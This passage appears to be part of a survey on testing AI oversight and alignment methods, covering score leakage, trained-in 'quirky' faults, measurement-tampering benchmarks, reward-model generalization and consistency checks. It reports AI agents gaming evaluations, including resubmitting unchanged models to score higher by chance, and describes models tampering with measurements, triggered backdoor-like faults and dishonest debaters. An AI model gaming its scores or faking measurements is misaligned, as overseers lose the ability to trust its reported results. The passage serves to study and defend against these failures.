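Experimenters can also limit what each score reveals. In another version of the experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agents only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. The agents did at least as well as they had with full scores. This restriction also makes it possible to calculate how misleading the validation score could be. After $T$ attempts with $j$ improvements, an agent can have received only a limited number of different sequences of replies,

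$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1},$$

because the first attempt always counts as an improvement. With $n$ validation examples, the error in the best model's measured accuracy is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta_j$. For 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, with 95 per cent confidence overall, the limit is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart, an error of 4.7 points would still change the PGR by about 0.24.

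The formula applies to new examples from the same source as the validation set, so it does not protect against shortcuts. If the most common answer is usually right throughout a dataset, an agent can exploit that in a single attempt.

This may be why limiting the number of scored attempts did so little in the weak-to-strong experiment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that a limit suppressed the agents' tricks only if it was extremely strict, around ten attempts over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents just used their attempts more carefully. These agents also had more reason to exploit the scores than Bertran and colleagues' agents, which had correct labels for their training data. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the score may be the only reliable information about which answers are correct.

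Many improvements found by automated search are real. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that when language models searched for faster versions of programs, 37 of 53 improvements carried over to withheld tests. The paper attributes the failures to gaming, but also describes one improvement that vanished on a large input only because data transfer speed limited every version equally.

### Developing on several datasets

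Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets and subjects during development. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a version of this in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each fault, they worked on three to five benchmarks at once. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test examples.

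The score for each benchmark was the fraction by which training closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers took the geometric mean of these fractions as the overall score, but set it to zero if the model did not improve on every benchmark.

An experiment with a single benchmark shows why this is useful. A team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the benchmark they were using, but 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent on two others they had never seen. The ordinary average of the three is about 20 per cent, which looks like modest progress, but the combined score would be zero.

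The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and all three improved their scores on their own benchmarks. All the benchmarks tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, but on average, each team's best method made almost no difference on the benchmarks that team hadn't seen.

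When agents worked on several benchmarks, the leading method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The researchers then used that hidden benchmark to choose between the leading methods, so they needed another test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, an automated auditor that holds simulated conversations with a model, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

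The reported development score is still biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it is the best of roughly 150. The researchers also disqualified 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, which Anthropic describes as nearly matching the released model's 72 per cent. But the agents in this experiment were developing against Petri itself, and the 65 per cent was the best of more than 50 attempts. This production result is more encouraging than the one with Sonnet 4, though it lacks the independent final test that the smaller models had.

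### Looking for shortcuts before using a dataset

Experimenters can look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier using only superficial features, such as length, formatting, writing style and how often an answer appears. It should be trained on correct labels so that it finds any pattern in those features. If the classifier has a PGR of 0.8, a method with a PGR of 0.7 on the same data might be relying only on the same features.

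The experimenter could then report results separately for the questions the classifier gets wrong. A method that relies on the same pattern will do badly on those questions, while a method that judges the content should do much better.

A classifier of this kind can find only the patterns that its features capture, and the agents found patterns that the researchers hadn't thought of. Two further checks don't require anyone to guess the shortcut. The first replaces the weak labels with random ones. If the method scores just as well, it isn't learning from the supervisor, although it may still be drawing on the student's knowledge, as unsupervised methods do. The second hides the questions and shows the method only the proposed answers. A high score would then strongly suggest a shortcut.

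Removing a shortcut is better than correcting for it afterwards. An experimenter could include only one solution to each mathematics problem, so that a method can't score well by picking the most common answer. For code, the experimenter could pair each working program with a copy that has a planted bug, which would make authorship much less informative about whether a program works.

The final test should use a dataset that other people built in a different way, and the experimenter should not change the method or any of its settings after first seeing a score on that dataset. If the experimenter revises the method after a disappointing result, the dataset has become part of development, and the revised method needs a new test dataset.

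## How can a scenario be designed so that a failing method is seen to fail?

A test can expose a failing method only if it includes enough questions on which success and failure lead to different answers. If a method is meant to do better than its supervisor, these are the questions where the supervisor's answer differs from the answer key, called the disagreement set.

### Scoring the disagreement set

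Suppose a supervisor is wrong about 150 of 1,000 yes/no questions. The table shows how four students might do.

| Student | Right where the supervisor is right (850) | Right where the supervisor is wrong (150) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good student | 840 | 90 (60%) | 93% |
| Perfect copy of the supervisor | 850 | 0 (0%) | 85% |
| Corrects 120 mistakes, makes 120 new ones | 730 | 120 (80%) | 85% |
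| Always contradicts the supervisor | 0 | 150 (100%) | 15% |

An experimenter has to report both overall accuracy and accuracy on the disagreement set. The copy's overall accuracy is almost as high as the good student's, and exactly as high as that of a student that corrects most of the supervisor's mistakes but makes an equal number of new ones. Accuracy on the disagreement set is highest for the student that always contradicts the supervisor.

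The disagreement set is small, so its score is imprecise. With 150 questions, a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Halving that error would take 600 disagreements, and so a test of 4,000 questions if the supervisor's accuracy stays the same. A smaller test can match this precision if it includes extra questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The overall accuracy calculation must then weight the questions the supervisor gets right and wrong by their original proportions.

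Mistakes in the answer key are also concentrated in the disagreement set. If the key is wrong on a random 10 of the 1,000 questions, the supervisor will have given the true answer to about 8.5 of them, and all of those will look like supervisor errors. A 1 per cent error rate in the key becomes more than 5 per cent in the disagreement set, so the questions in that set need the most careful checking.

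### A fault with a known trigger

The test is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows in advance what a failing method will answer. One way is to train a model to make a particular mistake. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt but follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob.

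| Question | Bob's rule for answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | The city is in the eastern hemisphere |
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Did this author write this book? | The author's first name is right |

Bob is right about Tokyo, which is both north and east, but wrong about Sydney and New York. His mistakes are systematic, and many of them are mistakes a person might make.

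The researchers used these models to test probes of their internal activity. They trained each probe on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. There, the correct answer is also the model's output, so the probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested it on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that learned to detect the truth gets an AUROC of 1 (guessing scores 0.5), while a probe that learned to predict the model's output gets 0.

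The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's, and 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than the training questions. In the harder test, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 over all the questions, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The unsupervised CCS and PCA probes each recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on all the questions, as intended, CCS recovered only 15 per cent and PCA only 36 per cent.

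A low score here can't be due to missing knowledge. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98 per cent of the gap, so the models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one.

The results depended on which layer of the network the probe read. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output. The researchers chose the layer with a rule that uses only the type of question the probe was trained on, so a developer could apply it too. But they proposed the rule partly because they had seen middle layers do better in these experiments, so the figures may overstate how well it works.

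Some of the models never properly learned Bob's rule. For questions about regional capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. The probe that did best overall scored about 0.04 below the floor, and because the range was so narrow, this gave a recovery of −103 per cent. An experimenter who trains a fault into a model should check that the fault is there before testing anything on the model.

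In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) reused the datasets to test whether detectors that had seen only Alice's easy questions could detect when a model was behaving like Bob. With only two names, a detector could succeed just because the name wasn't Alice, so they created 16 names for each character and tested on names that weren't in the detectors' training data. On all but one of the datasets they compared, detection got worse, often much worse, or stayed about the same.

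The answers to some questions also changed with difficulty. One dataset asks whether a city has more than 30,000 people and treats smaller cities as harder. All of Alice's easy examples therefore had the answer "true", and all of her hard test examples had the answer "false". A method could fail on that dataset for a reason unrelated to Bob, namely that it had never seen a false statement.

After these changes, no detector worked on every model and task. One of the best detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob disagree and 0.926 on questions where they agree. The second score is a good result but also a reason for caution, because Bob's answers are correct on those questions. The detector had learned to recognise when the model was using Bob's rule, which isn't the same as recognising a wrong answer.

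Researchers still use quirky models. *MechELK* (2026) includes them as one of three benchmarks for drawing out hidden knowledge, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites them as evidence that probes can recover correct answers from a model that gives wrong ones. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built a related model that gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Several methods found the word, but the researchers call their setting a proof of concept and recommend testing on more complex models.

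### Measurements that can be faked

A developer may judge a model's work by automatic measurements, such as software tests, instead of human opinion. A model trained to get good measurements might learn to tamper with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a method can tell a good result from a faked one.

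The simplest dataset consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code, and then three measurements show how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed list of contents includes a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and print the word "Diamond". All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone, which is called a fake positive. If the diamond were still there, it would be a real positive.

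Each dataset has a trusted part, made of simple cases in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted part in which they may be wrong. A method may use all the measurements but none of the correct answers for the untrusted part. Its score is the AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. A method that has only learned to predict the measurements, and does so perfectly, rates every positive case the same, so its AUROC is 0.5.

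| Dataset | What a fake positive looks like | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is gone but every sensor reports it | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story forges evidence of a profit | The best technique helped but stayed far from the ceiling |
| Text properties | A rewritten text has the expected features for the wrong reason | The best technique helped but stayed below the ceiling |
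| Function correctness | A program passes its tests but is wrong | No technique did much better than the simplest baselines |

One of the more successful techniques uses failed tampering. If a thief fools two sensors but not the third, the measurements contradict one another, so a probe can learn from such cases to recognise tampering. With a 350-million-parameter model, this technique scored 0.93 on the vault dataset.

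On the stories, some probes trained only on the trusted part scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank forged profits above real ones. GPT-4 wrote these stories, predicted what the auditor in each one would find, and supplied the "correct" answers. Any error it made in interpreting a story could therefore affect both the measurements and the answer key.

Roger and colleagues couldn't tell whether their techniques failed on function correctness because the techniques were inadequate or because the dataset lacked something that real tampering has. For instance, a program with an ordinary bug may pass some tests and fail others, so inconsistent results are not evidence of tampering. The models also had difficulty predicting the test results, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and did poorly even when trained on the correct answers. A low score is only weak evidence against a technique if the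 model can learn neither the right behaviour nor the wrong one.

Later researchers have borrowed the division into trusted and untrusted cases. Mallen and colleagues treat Alice's easy questions as trusted because a person could check them, and Johnston and colleagues use the same division for their detectors.

### Training data with two explanations

Researchers built faults into quirky models and the vault programs. Researchers can also look for faults that models already have, by choosing training data that fits two different rules equally well and test data that fits only one of them.

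Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, assembled 69 pairs of training and test sets for reward models, which here choose the response that better follows an instruction. In one pair, the better response is always shorter in the training set and always longer in the test set. A model that learned to choose the shorter response would get every training example right and every test example wrong.

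The pairs fall into two kinds. Extreme shifts greatly change the subject or the difficulty without targeting a particular mistake. Probing shifts target a suspected mistake, such as preferring short answers, flattering the user or repeating popular misconceptions.

On extreme shifts, a reward model with 30 billion parameters often did well. After training only on programming, it got 84 per cent of American history questions right. But on probing shifts, models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response when the prompt included an offer of $100 for disobeying. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give a wrong one, though nobody had trained them to do either.

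The 30-billion-parameter model followed instructions in 66 per cent of its choices but picked the response more likely as ordinary text in 70 per cent, so text likelihood predicted its choices better. A researcher who had used only extreme shifts would probably have concluded instead that the models had learned to recognise instruction-following.

Clymer and colleagues put 15 of the hardest pairs into a benchmark. Its main score, differential elicitation, is

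$$\text{DE} = \frac{S-Z}{T},$$

where $S$ is the accuracy on the test set after training on the other set, $Z$ is the accuracy of simply picking the likelier text, and $T$ is the accuracy after training on the test set's own kind of data. If $Z$ is 50 per cent and $T$ is 96 per cent, even a perfect method can reach only $(96-50)/96$, or 48 per cent, which happens to be the average ceiling on the benchmark. The best method, which uses the average difference in internal activity between good and bad responses, scored 12 per cent. It therefore closed about a quarter of the gap, and on 6 of the 15 pairs its accuracy was close to guessing or worse. Standard fine-tuning scored 4 per cent.

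That comparison is somewhat unfair to standard fine-tuning, since the researchers chose the 15 pairs partly because it did poorly on them. Across all the probing shifts, the best method led by 5 points instead of 8, and across the extreme shifts there was no difference. But standard fine-tuning still did badly on the probing shifts, scoring 9 per cent when random guessing scored 8.

Fine-tuning was the most accurate method on questions like those in training, scoring 94 per cent, while the method that did best on the benchmark scored 86 per cent. Anyone choosing a method by its accuracy on familiar questions would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

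### Does a trained-in fault resemble a natural one?

A fault that researchers train into a model may be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training. Quirky models learn the correct answers as well as the wrong ones, because in half their training they must answer correctly, as Alice. This probably keeps the truth prominent in their internal activity. A model that learned a human misconception from its training labels would not have practised giving the right answer.

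How researchers install the fault also affects the results. When Mallen and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small set of added weights, the most successful probe's recovery fell from 76 to 69 per cent. When they phrased the questions in at least ten different ways instead of one, CCS's recovery on one model fell from 67 to −1 per cent, while the most successful probe's fell by only 4 percentage points. Nobody knows which version is closest to a natural fault, so a method should work on several.

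Artificial faults don't always resemble one another. Johnston and colleagues tried a detector modelled on one that had worked well on "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers train to behave badly on a particular cue. It worked much less well on quirky models. Success on an artificial fault also may not carry over to natural mistakes, as the failure of Wen and colleagues' detector showed.

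Artificial faults are still useful, because a method that can't find a simple fault with a known trigger is unlikely to find a subtle one. The exception is a method that relies on something only natural faults have. For example, techniques that look for failed tampering need a model that sometimes tries to tamper and fails. But success on an artificial fault should be followed by a test on a natural one, such as the reward models' preference for disobedience when the prompt offers money.

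### Problems that larger models don't solve

Many faults disappear as models improve, and a method that fixes only those faults is of little use. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, therefore asks for datasets of problems that show flat scaling, where larger models do no better, or inverse scaling, where they do worse. The problems should also be realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as ones that might arise when AI systems do research.

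The invented scores below show the difference.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Task with flat scaling | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| Same flat task, after training on correct labels | 75% | 85% | 95% |

Suppose a developer introduces a new oversight method and moves from the medium model to the large one at the same time. On the ordinary task, the score would rise by 15 points even if the method did nothing. On the flat task, the larger model alone would not improve the score, so a rise of 15 points would be good evidence for the method. A flat task is also more likely to remain a problem for the next generation of models, which people will find hardest to supervise.

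The last row matters because a task can have flat scaling for uninteresting reasons. If the answer key is random, every model scores 50 per cent, and if the question can't be answered from the information given, a larger model won't help. On a useful task, larger models do better than smaller ones after training on correct labels, which shows that they are capable of it, but not when they are simply asked.

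The probing shifts that Clymer and colleagues used come close to this. Average accuracy improved between models of 3 and 30 billion parameters on the extreme shifts, but not on the probing shifts. Training on the right kind of data brought accuracy close to 100 per cent on most of the pairs, so the models were able to answer correctly. These results cover only a tenfold range of sizes and models from 2023, so anyone using the pairs now would have to check that current models still fail them.

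The Alignment Project also asks for a test of reward models on research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply follow general progress from more computing power and training on checkable tasks. This is demanding because most test questions with a reliable answer key are checkable tasks, so progress on such tasks is likely to raise the scores. Research advice is also a fuzzy task, so a reliable answer key would be hard to get.

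Another request is for a dataset on which debate should fail. A dishonest debater can sometimes make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent can't efficiently show where it goes wrong, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Researchers could use questions where this strategy works to test whether an improved form of debate fixes the problem. The project's page also suggests hiding some of an agent's actions from the judge, as a substitute for human limitations.

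### A worked design

Suppose an experimenter wants to test a new method for training a model to review code. The method is supposed to let a model trained on a hurried reviewer's verdicts catch faults that the reviewer misses, without rejecting many more working programs.

The test set has 500 working programs, each paired with a copy that contains one planted bug, so who wrote a program doesn't indicate whether it works. A large set of hidden tests serves as the answer key. The reviewer sees each program and its results on only two simple tests. The model under test sees the same two tests but never the hidden ones.

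In the first version, a fixed rule stands in for the reviewer and approves every program that passes both visible tests. This is unrealistic, but it means the experimenter knows exactly what a failing method will learn. The rule rejects 300 of the faulty copies and approves the other 200, whose bugs only show up on unusual inputs. It is therefore right about 800 of the 1,000 programs, which leaves a gap of 20 points between its accuracy and a perfect score.

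All 200 programs in the disagreement set are faulty, so a model could get every one of them right by rejecting everything. The experimenter has to compare them with the 500 working programs, which also pass the visible tests. Roger and colleagues make the same comparison between fake and real positives. The table gives some possible results.

| | Hidden faults caught (of 200) | Working programs approved (of 500) | Obvious faults caught (of 300) | Accuracy |
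|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's rule | 0 | 500 | 300 | 80.0% |
| Plain training on the verdicts | 20 | 490 | 295 | 80.5% |
| Method that rejects too much | 120 | 380 | 300 | 80.0% |
| Method that works | 120 | 480 | 297 | 89.7% |
| Ceiling, trained on hidden-test results | 160 | 485 | 298 | 94.3% |

Before testing the new method, the experimenter should run plain training, which ought to fail. It does in the table, where the trained model agrees with the reviewer's rule on 96.5 per cent of programs. If that model had caught 120 of the hidden faults, the scenario would be too easy, because the model would be ignoring the wrong rule without any help. The experimenter could then use more training examples or choose bugs that are harder to notice.

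The same model catches 160 of the hidden faults after training on correct labels, so a lack of ability wouldn't explain a poor result from the new method.

The experimenter should also decide in advance which result would count against the claim. One reasonable standard is that the method must catch at least 80 of the 200 hidden faults, half as many as the ceiling model, and approve at least 95 per cent of the working programs. If the method caught 40 faults, or 20 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way, so the claim would have failed. If it caught 75, the interval would run from about 31 to 44 per cent, which includes the required 40 per cent, so the experimenter would need more programs to decide.

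Once the method has failed, the experimenter can change one part of the scenario at a time to find out why. If the method works after the visible tests are removed from the prompt, the model was probably relying on them to predict the verdict. If the method catches bugs involving empty inputs but not very large ones, the failure is limited to one type of fault.

### Realism and control

People don't follow a fixed rule, so the next version should use real reviewers with ten minutes per program. Some will notice hidden faults, some will reject working programs because the style is unfamiliar, and many will be more lenient towards tidy code. The experimenter should first test them on a sample to check that they still miss enough faults for their judgements to differ from the known answers. The results will be more relevant to real code review but harder to explain, because a failing model could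 have learned any mixture of the reviewers' habits.

The published scenarios involve the same trade-off. Roger and colleagues consider the vault programs their least realistic dataset and function correctness the closest to a problem that developers will soon face. Their techniques worked on the vault programs but failed on function correctness, and the researchers could not identify why. Clymer and colleagues found natural faults, but they couldn't fully explain them either. They suspected that the models had learned to prefer more probable text because it had also been the better response in training. However, the strength of that pattern in the training data only weakly predicted the models' mistakes ($r = 0.2$). With a quirky model, researchers know the cause of the wrong answers because they wrote the rule.

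It makes sense to test a new method on the controlled version first, since that version is cheap to run and a failure there is easy to diagnose. But passing it shows only that the method can overcome one rule, which its designers may have had in mind when they built it. If the method then fails with real reviewers, the experimenter can look at the programs it got wrong, guess which of the reviewers' habits it picked up, and add that habit to the fixed rule. If the method now fails in the controlled version too, the guess was probably right, and other researchers have a cheap test for the same weakness.

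## What can be measured without an answer key?

A developer who uses a method on work that nobody can judge has no answer key, but can still collect some evidence about whether the method works. Answers that contradict each other can't all be right. Specialists may be able to rule out an answer without knowing the correct one, and a debate might help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. This evidence can reveal many failures, but showing that a method works also requires assumptions, which somebody has to test on questions with known answers.

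### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 50 per cent chance that it won't. The two figures should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 120. Whatever the true chance is, their errors must total at least 20 percentage points, and we can know this before the vote. If the model had said 70 and 30 per cent, this check would have found no error, even if the true chance of the bill passing was 10 per cent.

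The same reasoning applies to yes/no answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the opposite of each, 2,000 answers in all, and contradicts itself on 100 of the pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one right answer. The other 900 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. An experimenter could reject a claim that the model is 97 per cent accurate, but couldn't rule out that it is almost always wrong.

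Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. They look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown, and check whether the model's answers are related in that way. They tried this on chess, forecasting and legal decisions.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any person, so people can't check its rating of a single position. But the rules make some positions equivalent. Rotating the board changes nothing if there are no pawns and no castling, and a forced move can't change who is winning. Leela's ratings run from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The table shows how often they changed when they should have stayed the same or nearly the same.

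| Change to the position | Rating changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at zero after Black played it. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random questions can be misleading.

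Language models were much less consistent when they made forecasts. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities move only one way (a sprint record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
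| Bayes' rule: $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and to versions of the same suspects with better or worse criminal records. In 78 cases (5 per cent), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the version with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because each case had so few features that the model could easily apply a simple rule. They add that decisions made this way may still be legally wrong. The code reviewer who approves every program whose only fault is crashing on an empty input also applies a simple rule, and would pass most consistency checks.

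### Does consistency go with accuracy?

If more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, a developer could use consistency to compare models. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using ten consistency checks on questions that had since resolved. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

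They measured inconsistency by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $q$, this is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score nearly 0.06. Both pairs have sums 0.1 away from 1, but the second scores higher because an error of that size is more serious when one of the events is very unlikely.

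Some checks were good guides to accuracy. One requires the chance of $A$, multiplied by the chance of $B$ given $A$, to equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the simple check on an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of any positive correlation comes from better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They could calculate these correlations only because they knew how the questions had resolved.

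Consistency also becomes a weaker sign of accuracy once somebody tries to improve it directly. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of the checks while knowing nothing. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts improved on that check but not reliably on the others or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar with prompts. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite cut strong violations of the first rule in the table from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Unsupervised elicitation has the same problem when it rewards consistent answers, because consistency stops being independent evidence that the method worked.

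Newer models do well on some of these checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it covers, but its two checks compare the possible outcomes of a single event, which a model may well have considered together. Forecasts that a model makes separately can still conflict. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked for the probabilities of events and their opposites in separate queries. Each pair of probabilities should sum to 1, but the sums were off by a root mean square of about 0.22.

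The researchers then compared ways of repairing the forecasts, and found that the most accurate results were not the most consistent. Moving each set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and improved the Brier score by 2.8 per cent. A language model with no training for the task also removed every violation, but made the score 4.0 per cent worse. The researchers' own method, a model trained to reconcile forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, improved the score by 9.3 per cent but left 10 to 18 per cent of the inconsistency.

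Fixing a contradiction can make a correct answer wrong, because the contradiction doesn't show which answer is at fault. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a model gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote, and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. Changing both forecasts to 45 per cent removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was right and the change makes it wrong.

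### Agreement between models

A developer can also compare the answers of different models. Plain agreement rewards a model for saying what is popular, so Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a method called peer prediction. A separate model, which can be small, estimates how likely model T's answer is, first without any help and then after seeing model S's answer. Model S earns

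$$\log P(\text{T's answer} \mid \text{S's answer}) - \log P(\text{T's answer}).$$

If seeing S's answer raises the estimate from 25 to 75 per cent, S scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict other people's answers, including their mistakes, while an evasive or invented one doesn't.

The researchers prove that honest answers are a stable strategy, with the highest expected reward, if all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are related. A weaker version holds for models with different beliefs if there are enough of them and they are varied enough. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores produced by a model with only 0.135 billion parameters, and it recovered most of the truthfulness that earlier malicious training had removed. By contrast, a model that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when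 the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

These scores can only rank models. In the proof, "honest" means that a model reports its own answer, whether or not it is true. If S and T have learned the same misconception, S's wrong answer predicts T's very well and receives the full 1.1. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that training feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. Such errors are likely among models trained on much of the same text.

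### Experts who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but be certain that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this, which it calls complementary labels.

Suppose that each question has $K$ options, exactly one of them correct, and that a specialist rules out one of the $K-1$ wrong options, drawn at random. A model with accuracy $A$ never picks the ruled-out option when it is right. When it is wrong, it picks that option with probability $1/(K-1)$. The rate $r$ at which it picks ruled-out options is therefore

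$$r = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = 1-(K-1)r.$$

With four options ($K = 4$), a model that picks the ruled-out option 10 per cent of the time ($r = 0.10$) has an accuracy of $1 - 3 \times 0.10$, or 70 per cent. The paper's formula uses the rate at which the model avoids that option, $q = 1-r$, and gives the same result: $(K-1)q-(K-2) = 3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$.

The estimate depends on the option being chosen at random. To ensure this, Yin and colleagues propose assigning one specialist to each option, picking a specialist at random for each question, and asking only whether that specialist's option is correct. A "no" rules out the option, and a "yes" supplies an ordinary label. If specialists chose which option to reject, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one, which the model also rarely picks. The table shows how this would affect the estimate for a model whose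 true accuracy is 70 per cent.

| Share of the model's wrong answers that fall on the ruled-out option | Rate $r$ | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (specialists reject obviously wrong options) | 3% | 91% |
| 33% (random draw) | 10% | 70% |
| 60% (specialists reject tempting options) | 18% | 46% |

The specialists must also be right. Suppose there are 4,000 questions with four options each, and the whole profession agrees on a wrong answer to 400 of them. On those 400, the specialist for the wrong answer would say "yes" and the other three would say "no", including the one whose option is correct. If the experimenter asks one randomly chosen specialist per question, about 3,000 options will be rejected, and about 100 of those will be correct. A perfect model picks the rejected option in those 100 cases, so its estimated accuracy is $1 - 3 \times 100/3000$, or 90 per cent. A model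 that shares the profession's mistakes but is otherwise right never picks a rejected option, so its estimated accuracy is 100 per cent, although its true accuracy is 90. Shared errors therefore rank the worse model higher, as they do with an ordinary answer key.

A rejection also contains less information than a correct answer. Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes $1 + (K-2)/A$ complementary labels, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the model's accuracy. This is about 3.9 for four options and 70 per cent accuracy, and it grows quickly with more options and less accurate models. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 11 per cent with a standard deviation of about 16 points, even with 15 complementary labels for every ordinary one.

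With enough complementary labels, the estimates came within about 2 to 4 points of the accuracy measured from the full answer key on four sets of exam-style questions. However, the researchers generated the labels from that key instead of asking specialists. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real specialists wrongly reject the correct answer, which can only be measured on questions with known answers.

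The method is also limited to questions with a fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be put in this form. For example, engineers responsible for different parts of a product could each say whether a bug comes from their part. It is harder to see what the list would be for a question like what an experiment implies about a model's safety.

### A debate as the evaluator

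Developers can use scalable oversight to evaluate a model as well as to train it. They could train the model on an easier task, have it attempt the real one, and use debate or decomposition to judge whether it has generalised. Bowkis and colleagues note that this may be more efficient than training on the procedure's verdicts. It also keeps the verdicts more independent, since a model trained to win debates may learn whatever mistakes the judges make.

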